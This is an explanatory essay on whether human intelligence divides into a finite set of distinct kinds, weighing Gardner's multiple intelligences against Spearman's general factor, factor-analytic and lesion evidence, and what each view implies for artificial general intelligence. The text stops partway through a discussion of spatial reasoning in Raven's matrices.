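# Does human intelligence consist of a finite number of distinct kinds, and what would that mean for general AI?

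## What does it mean to say that intelligence comes in a finite number of kinds?

Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether human intelligence is one general capacity or a collection of separate ones. The second view is appealing because most people know someone who writes well but gets lost even with a map, and someone else who can take apart an engine but dreads writing a letter. In *The Hidden Intelligences*, an interview about his work, the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner similarly says that a person may be strong in linguistic intelligence but not in spatial intelligence, or the other way round.

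Some theorists go further and hold that the mind has a small, fixed set of distinct abilities, each with its own machinery in the brain, and that "general intelligence" therefore does not refer to anything real. If they are right, this matters for computer science as well as psychology, because many AI researchers describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks.

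### Gardner's list

The best-known theory of this type comes from Gardner (1983), who argued in *Frames of Mind* that people have seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in moving one's body and handling objects), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He had spent years on a hospital ward in Boston with patients who had lost one capacity to a stroke, tumour or wound but kept others. About a decade after the book, he added an eighth, the naturalist intelligence, the capacity to tell one plant, animal or cloud formation from another. Gardner (2025), in *Multiple Intelligences*, compares the mind to a set of semi-independent computers and thinks that most people have a mix of good, average and poor ones.

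Part of the dispute over the theory of multiple intelligences is about the word "intelligence". Gardner (2026), in *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, concedes that even his critics would have agreed and dropped the subject if he had written about "multiple talents". By choosing "intelligence", he challenged the psychologists who design IQ tests. The neutral phrase "kind of ability" avoids that dispute. It means a class of mental performance, such as spatial or linguistic, that somebody claims is distinct from the others.

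Gardner screens candidate intelligences in two stages. A candidate must first let people solve real problems and find new ones, in a way that at least some cultures value. The ability to recognise faces fails this test. Gardner grants that it seems relatively autonomous, has its own area in the nervous system and develops along its own path in childhood, but he does not think that cultures prize it. The philosopher of education John White (2008), in *Illusory Intelligences?*, finds this odd, since people who could not recognise their relatives, friends and colleagues could hardly have a social life. Because Gardner's list of seven leaves out a capacity with a respectable biological claim on the basis of a judgment about its worth, the total cannot be a count of what nature separates.

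Candidates that survive then face eight "signs". Music is a useful one to run through them, because psychologists still argue about whether it belongs.

Gardner gives most weight to the first sign, brain damage, and reports that different injuries impair the processing of musical and linguistic sequences. The second sign is the existence of savants and prodigies, people with one ability far above the rest. White mentions a man of 23 who can play a piano piece perfectly after three hearings. The third is a core operation, a basic mechanism that a particular sort of input sets off, such as the handling of pitch, rhythm or timbre in music. Fourth, the ability should develop along a recognisable path towards expert performance, as musical ability does from an infant's rudimentary singing to the work of a composer. Fifth, it should have a plausible evolutionary history. Gardner points to birdsong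 and suggests that elements of musical ability occur separately in several species and combine only in humans, though he warns that it is easier to speculate about this than to find facts.

The sixth sign is support from laboratory experiments. Two tasks that interfere with each other when a person does both at once probably share a mechanism. If someone could hum a tune and still remember a list of words as well as usual, that would count in favour of a separate musical ability.

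The seventh is support from correlations between test scores. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together across a group of people. At +1, a person's score on one test exactly determines their score on the other; around 0, it doesn't help predict the other score; below 0, high scores on one test tend to accompany low scores on the other. Gardner wants tests of one intelligence to correlate highly with each other and less highly with tests of the rest. For music, this evidence is hard to get by Gardner's own standards, because he considers paper-and-pencil tests suitable only for language, logic and perhaps spatial ability.

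The last sign is that people can express the ability in a system of symbols. Musical notation is an obvious case.

Music qualifies as an intelligence, but there is no rule for deciding from the eight signs which candidates qualify, and Gardner admits that selection is "reminiscent more of an artistic judgment than of a scientific assessment". White emphasizes this admission, with some justice. He notes that Gardner wrote in 1990 of admitting only candidates that met all or most of the signs, and that the two personal intelligences do not clearly meet that standard. Gardner himself had called the evidence for them sparse on four signs (evolution, exceptional individuals, experiments and test scores) and had conceded that they have no symbols of their own. He included them chiefly because he felt that they matter enormously in many societies. Gardner replied to the charge of subjectivity that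 White was naive if he thought science began with anything other than one analyst's judgment. White answers that a conjecture becomes science only if something could refute it, and that nobody can tell when a candidate has failed.

White has a strong case about the number. His case is weaker if he means that the abilities are therefore not distinct, because a loose admission rule could still have admitted some separate abilities. The theory is also somewhat more open to evidence than he suggests. Gardner would merge musical and spatial intelligence if convinced that they correlate highly, and would split logical from mathematical ability if convinced that they differ. Test scores can therefore be evidence for or against particular entries on his list.

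### The argument in five steps

The case against general intelligence, and from there against general AI as engineers usually imagine it, runs as follows.

1. Mental abilities can come apart: a person can have one, or lose one, without the others.
2. Each separable ability has its own neural system.
3. These systems form a finite set.
4. So there is no single general intelligence.
5. So artificial general intelligence is either a confused aim or a list of abilities to complete.

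The usual evidence for step 1 is the double dissociation. Suppose a patient loses language after a stroke but can still reason. That alone proves little, because the language tests may have been harder, and a generally weakened brain fails at hard tasks first. A second patient who can no longer reason but still talks normally strengthens the case, because difficulty can't explain both patients. Gardner (2026), in *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence*, cites two people with severe aphasia (loss of language through brain injury) who could still work out hidden rules for changing strings of digits, which is one half of a double dissociation.

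Step 1 alone does not establish step 2. White observes that an injury that abolishes speech shows only that the damaged tissue was necessary for speech. The same tissue might serve many other functions. To reach step 2, a theorist must show that the system is a module, a mental or neural subsystem that specialises in one kind of input or task and works largely independently of the rest.

Step 4 conflicts with one of the oldest findings in psychology. When many people take many different mental tests, nearly all the correlations between tests are positive, a result called the positive manifold. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many tests by a smaller number of unobserved dimensions. The general factor, or g, is the single dimension that summarises the positive manifold, so it describes a pattern in the scores of a population. It is a further claim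 that a single thing inside each person's head produces that pattern. Separate brain systems might be evidence against this further claim, but not against the pattern itself.

Step 5 applies the argument to machines, where the same four premises seem to support two opposite conclusions. One is that AGI makes no sense, because an engineer trying to build general intelligence has no target, much as a surgeon would have none if asked to transplant the "general organ" behind the heart, liver and kidneys. The other is that AGI is a finite task, in which the engineer lists the human abilities, builds or trains a system for each, tests each system against a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems), and stops when every system passes.

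The split arises because "general" can mean either a single faculty that does everything or competence across a wide range of tasks, however many faculties supply it. Readers who have the first meaning in mind will take step 4 to rule out AGI, while those who have the second in mind will take it as a list of the abilities an AGI needs. The difference has become a practical one with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. One such network can translate, write programs and discuss contract law, so it clearly has range, but this doesn't settle whether one ability or several lie behind that range.

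Gardner accepts the early steps of the argument and rejects the idea of a single intelligence, but he does not draw the argument's conclusion. In *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet*, Gardner (2026) writes of "the very real likelihood of AGI", meaning systems smarter than human beings and perhaps smarter than the whole human community. That definition is more demanding than matching people across the range of mental tasks, and he evidently sees no confusion in it.

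### Four senses of "finite"

Step 3 is uncontroversial in one sense. A brain has a finite number of cells and connections, so any inventory of its parts is trivially finite. This would be equally true of a brain with a single all-purpose system and a brain with ten million tiny specialised ones, so nothing interesting follows from it.

A theorist who talks of seven or eight intelligences normally means more than that the number is finite. The theorist also means that the set is small and has natural boundaries, which exist in the mind rather than being imposed by whoever classifies it. Gardner compares his intelligences to bodily organs, which do have such boundaries. But in the same chapter he calls them "useful fictions" and describes the underlying abilities as continuous with one another. His readers have tended to remember the comparison to organs more than these qualifications.

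The set might also be closed, meaning that practice can strengthen existing intelligences but neither learning nor culture can add a new one. Chess and constitutional law seem to challenge this idea, since people invented both and now have skills in them that their ancestors lacked. Gardner's later answer, as White reports it, is that these are "domains", which culture creates and in which people use the intelligences they have as members of the species. White thinks this answer wrecks the theory, because Gardner had defined an intelligence partly by its symbol system and its expert performances, and both now belong to the domains.

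Finally, somebody's written list might be complete. A set can be closed even if the list of its members is incomplete, just as an anatomist's catalogue can miss an organ even though the body grows no new ones. When Gardner added the naturalist intelligence, he showed that his first list was incomplete, but not that the set was open, since on his account people relied on this capacity to survive long before he named it. He has never claimed that his list is complete, and he wrote at the start that there would never be a master list "of three, seven, or three hundred intelligences" that all investigators could endorse. On the website Multiple Intelligences Oasis, he has since considered adding a "historical intelligence", though he worried that one more addition would open a Pandora's box.

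The denial of general intelligence in step 4 requires real boundaries between the abilities and a list that has not left out a general one. The list need not be closed or short, because three hundred separate abilities would count against a single intelligence just as well as seven. But if there were seven specialised systems plus one that takes part in every task, they would make a finite set of eight, so step 3 would be true and step 4 would be in serious doubt. Gardner has no objection to a central mechanism that integrates the others, and would revise his theory if he became convinced that such a mechanism routinely combines the several intelligences. Yet when neuroscientists described brain circuits that support abstract reasoning across many subjects, he classified them as part of logical-mathematical intelligence. A theorist with that much freedom over labels could find a general system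 and still record it as another specialised one.

The "confused aim" version of step 5 needs step 4 and a further premise, that a machine could be general only by having the single faculty that people turn out to lack. No count of abilities supports this premise, and the human case fits it poorly. If people handle law, cookery and bereavement with separate abilities alone, a machine that matched them would not need a single faculty either.

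The "list to complete" version assumes much more. Without natural boundaries, the builder cannot say where one item ends and the next begins. If the set is not closed, it can grow during the work, and if the list is incomplete, the builder can finish every item and still leave something out. White would expect the list never to end. He takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle the view that intelligence is the flexible fitting of means to goals, so the boxer, the surgeon, the poet and the salesman each have their own kind, and there are as many kinds as there are human goals.

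The kinds of intelligence may also depend on one another. In a guest essay on Gardner's website, Mia Keinanen (2025) asks whether the other intelligences could exist at all without bodily intelligence. She connects the question with Moravec's paradox, the observation that engineers have found difficult reasoning easier to automate than the perception and movement of a small child. If the other intelligences do depend on the bodily one, AI builders could not finish language and mathematics first and leave the body until last.

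## Do people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at the others?

On average they do. The classic evidence comes from the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* in 1904. In a village school he tested how finely 24 children could tell apart musical pitches, shades of grey and weights, and compared the results with ratings of their cleverness in class and their common sense outside it. At a preparatory school with 33 boys he had examination results to work with, plus a pitch test and a ranking in music for the 22 who took lessons. He observed these correlations at the second school:

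| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Most surprisingly, the boys' ability to hear small differences in pitch was linked much more strongly to doing well in classics than to doing well in music.

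The best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually, but Spearman did not count him as evidence against the theory. A correlation is a tendency, so it will have exceptions. If two sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a third of the people who are above average on one test are below average on the other. So even if Spearman's finding is right, we should expect to know good writers who are bad at reading maps.

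### The one-factor model

Spearman supposed that every performance depends on one common function and on something specific to that performance. In modern notation, with all scores in standard units (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), a person's score on test *i* is

score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × g + s*ᵢ*

Here λ*ᵢ* is the test's loading, which equals its correlation with g, and s*ᵢ* is the part of the score specific to the test, including luck on the day. The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. Two tests then have only g in common, so their correlation is the product of their loadings.

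Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on g, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a mental rotation test (judging whether two drawings show the same object turned round) 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and rotation at 0.40, and arithmetic and rotation at 0.35. The square of a loading is the share of the variance, or spread in people's scores, that g accounts for. That is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 25% for rotation, an average of 46%. So even if the model is exactly right and all the correlations are positive, g accounts for less than half of the variance in these scores.

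Three tests can hardly disprove the model, because three loadings can be chosen to match the three correlations. Four tests have four loadings but six correlations, so the model can fail. If the tests are A, B, C and D, the model requires three products to be equal: the correlation of A with B times that of C with D, the correlation of A with C times that of B with D, and the correlation of A with D times that of B with C. Each product equals all four loadings multiplied together. For classics, French, mathematics and music in the table above, the three products are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42. For classics, English, pitch and music, they are 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34. This is a close fit for so few boys, although many small overlapping influences could produce the same pattern without any single cause.

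Spearman claimed more than his data could support. Unreliable measurements make a correlation look weaker than it is, so he corrected for this. In the village school, the average correlation between the ratings of intelligence and the sensory tests was 0.38, while the ratings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25. He divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 and reported a "true" correlation of 1.01, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. After averaging this with other estimates, he arrived at 1.00 and concluded that whatever is common to the intelligences is identical to whatever is common to the senses. Twenty-four children are too few to support that conclusion. He also found an exception to his own model. Two Latin exercises shared something that two French exercises did not, and vice versa, so similar tasks could overlap in ways that g did not explain.

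### From separate abilities to a hierarchy

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone focused on such overlaps. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, Thurstone and Thurstone (1941) gave sixty tests to eighth-grade children in fifteen Chicago schools, over eleven one-hour sessions, and analysed the 710 complete sets of results. They looked for dimensions that would let them describe each test using as few as possible. This was partly a choice about how to describe the data, because factor analysis allows many equally accurate descriptions of the same correlations, much as a cartographer can turn the grid on a map without moving the towns.

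Across this and their earlier studies, they considered six "primary mental abilities" clearly established: verbal comprehension, word fluency, space, number, memorising and inductive reasoning. Testing separates the first two more easily than intuition does. A test in which children picked the synonym of a difficult word from a printed list had a loading of 0.68 on verbal comprehension and practically zero on fluency. A test in which they wrote down three synonyms for each of a series of easy adjectives had a loading of practically zero on comprehension and 0.51 on fluency. Although both tests involve synonyms, children may do well on them for different reasons.

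The six abilities still correlated with one another. Thurstone and Thurstone therefore applied factor analysis to the abilities themselves, just as researchers do to tests, and found a general factor. They wrote that it might be Spearman's, and that inductive reasoning was the ability most closely related to it. They still objected to describing a child by a single IQ, which they regarded as a useful average that people mistook for a measurement of one basic thing. But from then on the two sides had much less to disagree about, because the evidence showed both distinguishable abilities and a general factor.

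John Carroll set out the standard form of this compromise in 1993, after reanalysing decades of test data. He arranged abilities in three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had already developed a similar scheme around broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised ability (using acquired knowledge). Psychologists later merged the two schemes into Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, now the standard hierarchy of human abilities.

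Horn and Carroll disagreed about g, even though the combined theory carries both their names. Stankov (2017) reports in *Overemphasized "g"* that Horn never accepted Carroll's reasons for putting g at the top and preferred a hierarchy that stopped at correlated broad abilities. One of Horn's arguments was that people build up knowledge by applying their reasoning ability, and that their interests and beliefs about themselves guide where they apply it. Knowledge would then be distinct from reasoning and from any g above both. Stankov himself thinks that traces of fluid reasoning must remain in the knowledge it helped to build, so a general factor close to both makes sense.

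Horn held a minority view. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), which opened a journal's centenary tribute to Spearman, describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Psychologists agree less about the broad abilities in the middle, including how many there are. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) point to evidence that general intelligence and fluid reasoning are nearly the same thing, and question whether it is still useful to divide ability into fluid and crystallised.

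### How general is the general factor?

If different collections of tests produced different general factors, g would just reflect the choice of tests. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked this on 436 adults, most of them twins raised apart or the twins' family members. They took 42 tests from three batteries, designed by different psychologists with different ideas of what intelligence includes. One emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another nonverbal reasoning and the visualisation of patterns, and the third was the widely used Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The researchers extracted a separate g from each battery and found correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 between them.

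This is stronger evidence than earlier studies offered. Some of them compared g scores calculated from the same tests by different statistical methods, and Johnson and colleagues note that such scores are almost mathematically certain to agree when all the tests correlate positively. Their own three batteries had no test in common. But to keep the testing manageable, the project left out several tests from the original batteries, including those of auditory ability, representational drawing, aiming and social perception. The study therefore provides little evidence about music, movement or social skill, the abilities on Gardner's list that least resemble what IQ tests measure.

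Stankov makes a broader version of this complaint. He accepts that g exists but calls it a "diminutive general". He argues that researchers after Spearman soon dropped simple sensory tasks and concentrated on "higher mental processes", which correlate best with one another. In Carroll's data the average correlation between tests was 0.29, and Stankov estimates that g accounts for about 35% of the variance. In five studies that also included sensory tasks, the average was about 24%. Johnson and colleagues suggest perhaps half, but squaring and averaging the loadings they report for their 42 tests gives 38%, much closer to Stankov's 35%.

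Newer tasks also vary in how strongly they correlate with intelligence. Stankov cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies, with 13,740 participants, in which success at running a simulated company or town correlated with intelligence at 0.43. In his own study, tests of resistance to errors of judgment, such as overconfidence and hindsight bias, had an average correlation of only 0.17 with fluid and crystallised ability. These tests hardly correlated even with one another (0.06 on average), so they do not seem to measure a separate kind of ability called rationality. A dimension that accounts for a quarter to a third of the differences between people across so many tasks is substantial, but it does not account for most of those differences, and its size depends on which tasks psychologists include.

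### A direct test of Gardner's list

In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser and her colleagues Ashton and Vernon gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The participants also took a separate test of general cognitive ability, filled in a personality inventory and rated their own abilities. Most domains included a nonverbal test so that verbal skill would not dominate the results.

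Every purely cognitive test correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not. With 200 people, a correlation of only about 0.14 is significant by the usual standard, so any link between these tests and general ability must have been weak. The tests as a whole still correlated positively with one another and had a large general factor. The two tests most strongly related to this factor were a mathematical reasoning test and a classification task that Visser had chosen to represent naturalist intelligence. Sorting living things into groups apparently relies heavily on the same general ability as solving mathematical problems.

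The participants' estimates of their own abilities correlated with their performance for some of the intelligences but not for others.

The result for music looks very different from Spearman's corrected correlation of 0.70 between music and general intelligence. He relied on a ranking of pupils taking music lessons, which may have reflected diligence and quick learning as well as an ear for music. I would not give his figure from about two dozen boys much weight compared with a direct test of 200 people.

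Whether these results refute Gardner depends on how independent his theory requires the intelligences to be. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (Waterhouse, 2023) quotes a passage in which Gardner and a colleague accepted that a significant correlation among the faculties, "as measured by appropriate assessments", would invalidate their supposed independence. Most of his proposed intelligences fail that standard. His own criterion for test scores is weaker, since correlations can be higher within an intelligence than between intelligences even if all of them are positive. According to RIOT IQ's *The g Factor vs. Gardner's Multiple Intelligences*, Visser and her colleagues found that each domain involved a blend of g and other cognitive abilities, which is compatible with the weaker criterion.

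RIOT IQ's *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind* reproduces a passage in which Gardner acknowledges that almost every test of ability correlates at least a little with the others. But according to Waterhouse's summary, he objected that Visser's tests all relied on linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. A test of spatial ability that also requires reasoning will correlate with other tests that require reasoning, even if spatial ability itself is unrelated to reasoning.

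Visser and her colleagues replied that the important question is whether people's performance differs for the same reasons across tasks, and that the use of language or reasoning in those tasks does not settle it. They are right about language. The Chicago children who wrote down synonyms for easy adjectives all knew the words, so verbal comprehension did not explain the differences in their scores. Reasoning is a harder case, because it may be what makes a spatial puzzle difficult for some people. But if logical-mathematical intelligence affects performance in nearly every domain that psychologists can test, it is in effect a general ability.

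The authors also asked Gardner to provide tests of his own, but there are still no standard measures of the eight intelligences. Waterhouse reports that Gardner decided not to be directly involved in testing. On Multiple Intelligences Oasis, he writes that he cannot take seriously a test that claims to determine a person's intellect. He is entitled to distrust tests, but rejecting the available ones without offering a replacement makes it very difficult to find out whether the intelligences are independent.

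Some researchers have tried tasks closer to Gardner's approach. Waterhouse describes a study of 294 children who took a set of his assessment tasks, covering six of the intelligences, and a conventional aptitude battery. The six intelligences formed a single factor, which Waterhouse takes as evidence against their independence. But the aptitude tests formed a second factor, and no general factor covered both sets, which gives some support to Gardner's claim that ordinary tests miss something. She also mentions an earlier analysis in which linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial scales did separate. In another study no model fitted well, and the best one treated the intelligences as correlated but partly distinct. The researchers used different tests, so their results are hard to combine into one conclusion.

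### Spatial and emotional ability

Spatial ability has the better claim to be a distinct kind, since it is on Gardner's list, is one of the six Chicago abilities, and appears in CHC theory as visual processing. Thurstone and Thurstone found that three tests of mentally rotating simple objects loaded 0.52 to 0.68 on a space factor. Johnson and colleagues' results also suggest that spatial ability is partly independent of g. Their mental rotation test loaded 0.48 on g, compared with about 0.81 for the vocabulary tests, so g accounted for 23% of the variance in rotation scores and about 66% in vocabulary scores. Most of the variation in rotation scores must therefore come from something other than g, although some of that is measurement error.

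Spatial ability is less clearly one thing. In the Chicago data, two paper mazes formed their own factor and loaded only 0.28 and 0.33 on the space factor. In one of the batteries that Johnson and colleagues used, the factor for spatial tasks and the factor for remembering pictures correlated at 0.33, the lowest of any pair in that battery. Another battery had only one clearly spatial test and produced no spatial factor. That test joined a broader group with tests of mechanical knowledge and of finding hidden figures. A factor analysis can therefore miss an ability just because the battery has too few tests of it.

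Spatial ability is also not cleanly separate from mathematical ability. After accounting for g, the Wechsler mental arithmetic test still correlated with the spatial factor from one battery and the figural reasoning factor from another, but not with the numerical reasoning factor. This is awkward for Gardner, who puts arithmetic and spatial ability in different intelligences. The spatial tests also all use small figures that a person can view without moving around, so they are poor evidence about how well someone can find their way through an unfamiliar town.

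Emotional ability is a more recent candidate. Salovey and Mayer began work on emotional intelligence in the 1990s, and in one of their tests people rate how strongly photographed faces express various emotions. Stankov reports that MacCann and colleagues proposed in 2014 adding emotional intelligence to CHC theory as a broad ability, alongside fluid reasoning and visual processing. Another group scored the same data differently and also found a broad emotional factor. Emotional ability would then be distinct but still fall under g in the hierarchy, so it would not be autonomous in Gardner's sense.

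Stankov thinks the proposal may be premature because of how the tests are scored. An arithmetic problem has a right answer, but the scoring key for a question about a face usually comes from other test-takers' answers. A high score then means that someone reads faces as most people do. That could be a skill, but people from another culture might score low only because they read faces by different conventions. The scores also correlate at 0.42 with agreeableness, a personality trait. Ability tests normally have almost no correlation with personality, and the highest in Stankov's own work was below 0.30, for openness to experience. Until researchers can separate the ability to read emotions from a disposition to agree with other people, emotional intelligence has a weaker claim than spatial ability to be a distinct kind of intelligence.

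### Correlated scores and separate systems

All of this evidence is about differences between people. Homes with large kitchens tend to have large living rooms, because some families can afford more space than others, but the kitchen and living room are still separate rooms. Similarly, language and spatial reasoning could use entirely separate brain systems even though people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. The positive manifold is therefore evidence only against the claim that these abilities vary independently across people.

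Low correlations are just as ambiguous, because they depend on who takes the tests. Thurstone and Thurstone warned that a vocabulary test might measure verbal comprehension in schoolchildren but perceptual speed in college graduates, who would all know the words and differ only in how fast they worked. In one of Spearman's smaller groups, keen senses at first appeared to go with low intelligence, with a correlation of −0.25. After he corrected for age, which was related to both measures, and for errors of measurement, the correlation for the same children became +0.41. He thought the group was too small to prove much else.

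Factor analysis cannot detect a capacity that works equally well in everybody, however important it is. Nearly every child learns a first language, for example, and to the extent that they all do it equally well, the mechanism responsible cannot produce a factor. Correlations across people also don't show what happens when one person's abilities change. Similarly, homes with larger kitchens tend to have larger living rooms, but moving the wall between the two rooms in one home enlarges one and shrinks the other.

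## Do different abilities depend on different parts of the brain?

Some abilities do. The evidence for a separate brain system is strong for language, fairly good for working out what other people think, and weak for most of the other abilities on Gardner's list. Neuroscientists have also found a network that becomes active during many kinds of difficult task, which counts against the view that the brain has only specialised systems.

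The evidence comes mainly from two methods. Neuropsychologists test people with lesions, which are areas of damage left by a stroke, tumour or wound, to find out which abilities they have lost. Other researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen during a task and so roughly shows which areas are working harder. A lesion can show that an area was necessary for an ability, but researchers can't choose where the damage falls. fMRI can cover a whole healthy brain, but an area may be active during a task that the person could do just as well without it.

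### What a double dissociation can show

In a double dissociation, one patient might lose only language and another only reasoning. This pattern can't arise just because one test is harder than the other, but it could still have explanations other than two separate systems.

Two people can each lose an ability the other keeps, even when both abilities depend on the same organ. A short-sighted person can read a book but not a distant road sign, and a long-sighted person can read the sign but not the book, though people use the same eyes for both.

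Brain injuries can also impair two abilities separately even when the abilities share many of the same brain processes. Suppose arithmetic needs brain areas A and B, and spelling needs B and C. An injury to A harms only arithmetic and an injury to C harms only spelling, so the two patients show a double dissociation even though both abilities rely on B. To show that the abilities have nothing important in common, researchers need further evidence, such as scans in which the areas used for arithmetic don't become more active when people spell.

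Lesions can also make separate abilities look like one. Neighbouring brain areas often share an artery, so a stroke tends to damage them together. If arithmetic depends on only one of them, most patients who have lost arithmetic will still have damage in both, and a map that checks each point of the brain separately will wrongly link arithmetic to both. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, warn that this problem distorts maps made with simpler statistical methods. They built a model to separate the areas that matter for a test from those that are often damaged at the same time.

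### Language and reasoning

The best-documented specialised system is the one for language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a network of connected areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The network responds most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to lists of made-up words, so it seems to deal with both grammar and word meanings. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active both when people produce language and when they understand it.

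This system differs somewhat from the one many textbooks describe. According to Fedorenko and her co-authors, Broca's area plans speech movements and Wernicke's area processes speech sounds, but neither is sensitive to meaning.

The language network responds little when people do mathematics, reason logically, hold information in mind, read computer code or think about someone else's beliefs. It does not respond to music either, according to *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks*. The result for computer code is especially surprising because programs consist largely of words and symbols arranged by strict syntax.

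Scans can't show whether people need the network for thinking, but studies of people with severe aphasia can. Fedorenko and colleagues cite patients who had lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but could still solve mathematical problems, plan ahead, reason about causes, find their way around and understand what another person believed. The researchers who tested them checked that the impairment affected language itself and not just hearing or speech. Gardner's two patients who could still work out hidden rules for changing strings of digits fit the same pattern.

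For the other half of the double dissociation, the review cites people who have difficulty reasoning although their language is largely intact. The better examples are adults who struggle to solve problems after a brain injury but keep full command of language. The review also cites people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who have intellectual disabilities and, according to the review, nearly typical language. These genetic conditions affect the brain throughout its development, so they provide little evidence about which system does what in an adult.

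Other researchers doubt that reasoning survives the loss of language so well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people with aphasia and 23 without it, all of whom had had a single left-hemisphere stroke. In one task, which requires reasoning but no speech, they put pictures in order to tell a story. Those with aphasia earned an average of 34.8% of the available points, and the others earned 60.8%. In another task, which requires less reasoning, they pointed out what was missing from a drawing. Those with aphasia averaged 49.0%, and the others averaged 68.5%.

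After the researchers allowed for age, education, time since the stroke and lesion size, only the difference on the story task was statistically significant. They concluded that language supports complex reasoning, possibly because people talk themselves through a problem.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The average lesion was 136 cubic centimetres in the group with aphasia and 32 in the other, and a statistical adjustment for size does not account for which neighbouring areas the larger lesions reached. The gap between the groups was also large on both tasks (26 points on one and about 20 on the other), so a significant result on only one does not establish that reasoning suffered more. By the published norms, five of the 37 people with aphasia were significantly impaired on the story task and seven on the missing-part task, the opposite of what Baldo and colleagues would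 lead us to expect.

Their earlier work provides better evidence. People with aphasia did disproportionately badly on visual puzzles that required them to work out relations, compared with puzzles that only required them to complete a pattern.

Even so, the averages are compatible with the individual cases. People who lose language often reason less well, perhaps because the stroke also damaged nearby brain areas or because they have lost a useful aid. Inner speech could be like pencil and paper in long multiplication. Most people do worse without them, but a few can multiply in their heads. If some people with severe aphasia reason normally, language can't be necessary for reasoning in adults, even if it helps.

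The evidence from people who never fully learned a language is harder to interpret. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman known as Chelsea, who was born deaf, first received hearing aids at 32, and acquired only limited language. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but poorly on the story task and other tests of reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues cite other people deprived of language who learned mathematics and could reason about relations and causes, although some kinds of reasoning developed late. Someone who grows up without language also misses most of what other people could have told her, so a case like Chelsea's can't separate the effects of lacking language and lacking instruction.

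The language network also shows why activity on a scan is not enough to establish that an ability depends on part of the brain. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network is active when people make sense of events without words, but that they can do this without it. The evidence for the second claim came from two people with global aphasia, whose lesions had destroyed much of the network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and one could write only 2 names out of 60. From scans alone, the researchers might have concluded that understanding events was partly a linguistic ability.

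### Mathematics

Arithmetic seems more likely than most kinds of thinking to depend on language. Children learn it largely through words, and it has something like a grammar. Reversing the numbers in 12 − 5 changes the meaning, just as swapping the nouns does in "the dog bit the man". Some brain scans have also shown activity during calculation in left-hemisphere areas associated with language.

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) tested this possibility in three men with large left-hemisphere lesions. The men had lost grammar but could still carry out complex operations with Arabic numerals.

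This result also counts against an old theory of aphasia. According to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, the neurologist Henry Head thought that people with aphasia could no longer purposefully use symbols of any kind, although they could still do tasks that required only simple perception. But these men purposefully used numerals, which are symbols.

Three patients are enough to refute the claim that adults need grammar to calculate, because a single clear case would do so. They don't refute the claim that children need language to learn arithmetic. The British Psychological Society points out that the men had not had brain damage from birth. They could have learned arithmetic through language and later stopped needing language to do it.

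Mathematics may not have a brain system of its own. In their review, Fedorenko and colleagues list it among the functions of the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult tasks. The same network responds when people try to remember positions in a grid, which has more to do with spatial ability than with numbers. Gardner therefore has good support for separating logical-mathematical intelligence from linguistic intelligence, but much less for claiming that the logical-mathematical system is specialised.

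### Spatial ability

Some people also keep their spatial ability after losing language. Besides the patients who could still find their way around, Baldo and colleagues mention an earlier study of 41 stroke patients, in which language scores were unrelated to success at copying patterns with blocks. People with and without aphasia also did about equally well at matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, averaging 81% and 84%.

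The boundary between spatial ability and reasoning is much less clear. In Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, one of the most widely used tests of fluid reasoning, each item is a grid of geometric figures with one missing, and the test-taker chooses the figure that completes it. Some items are mainly visuospatial, because people can solve them by mentally adding or removing shapes. Psychologists call other items verbal-analytic, because people have to discover an abstract rule, for example that each row contains one figure of each type.

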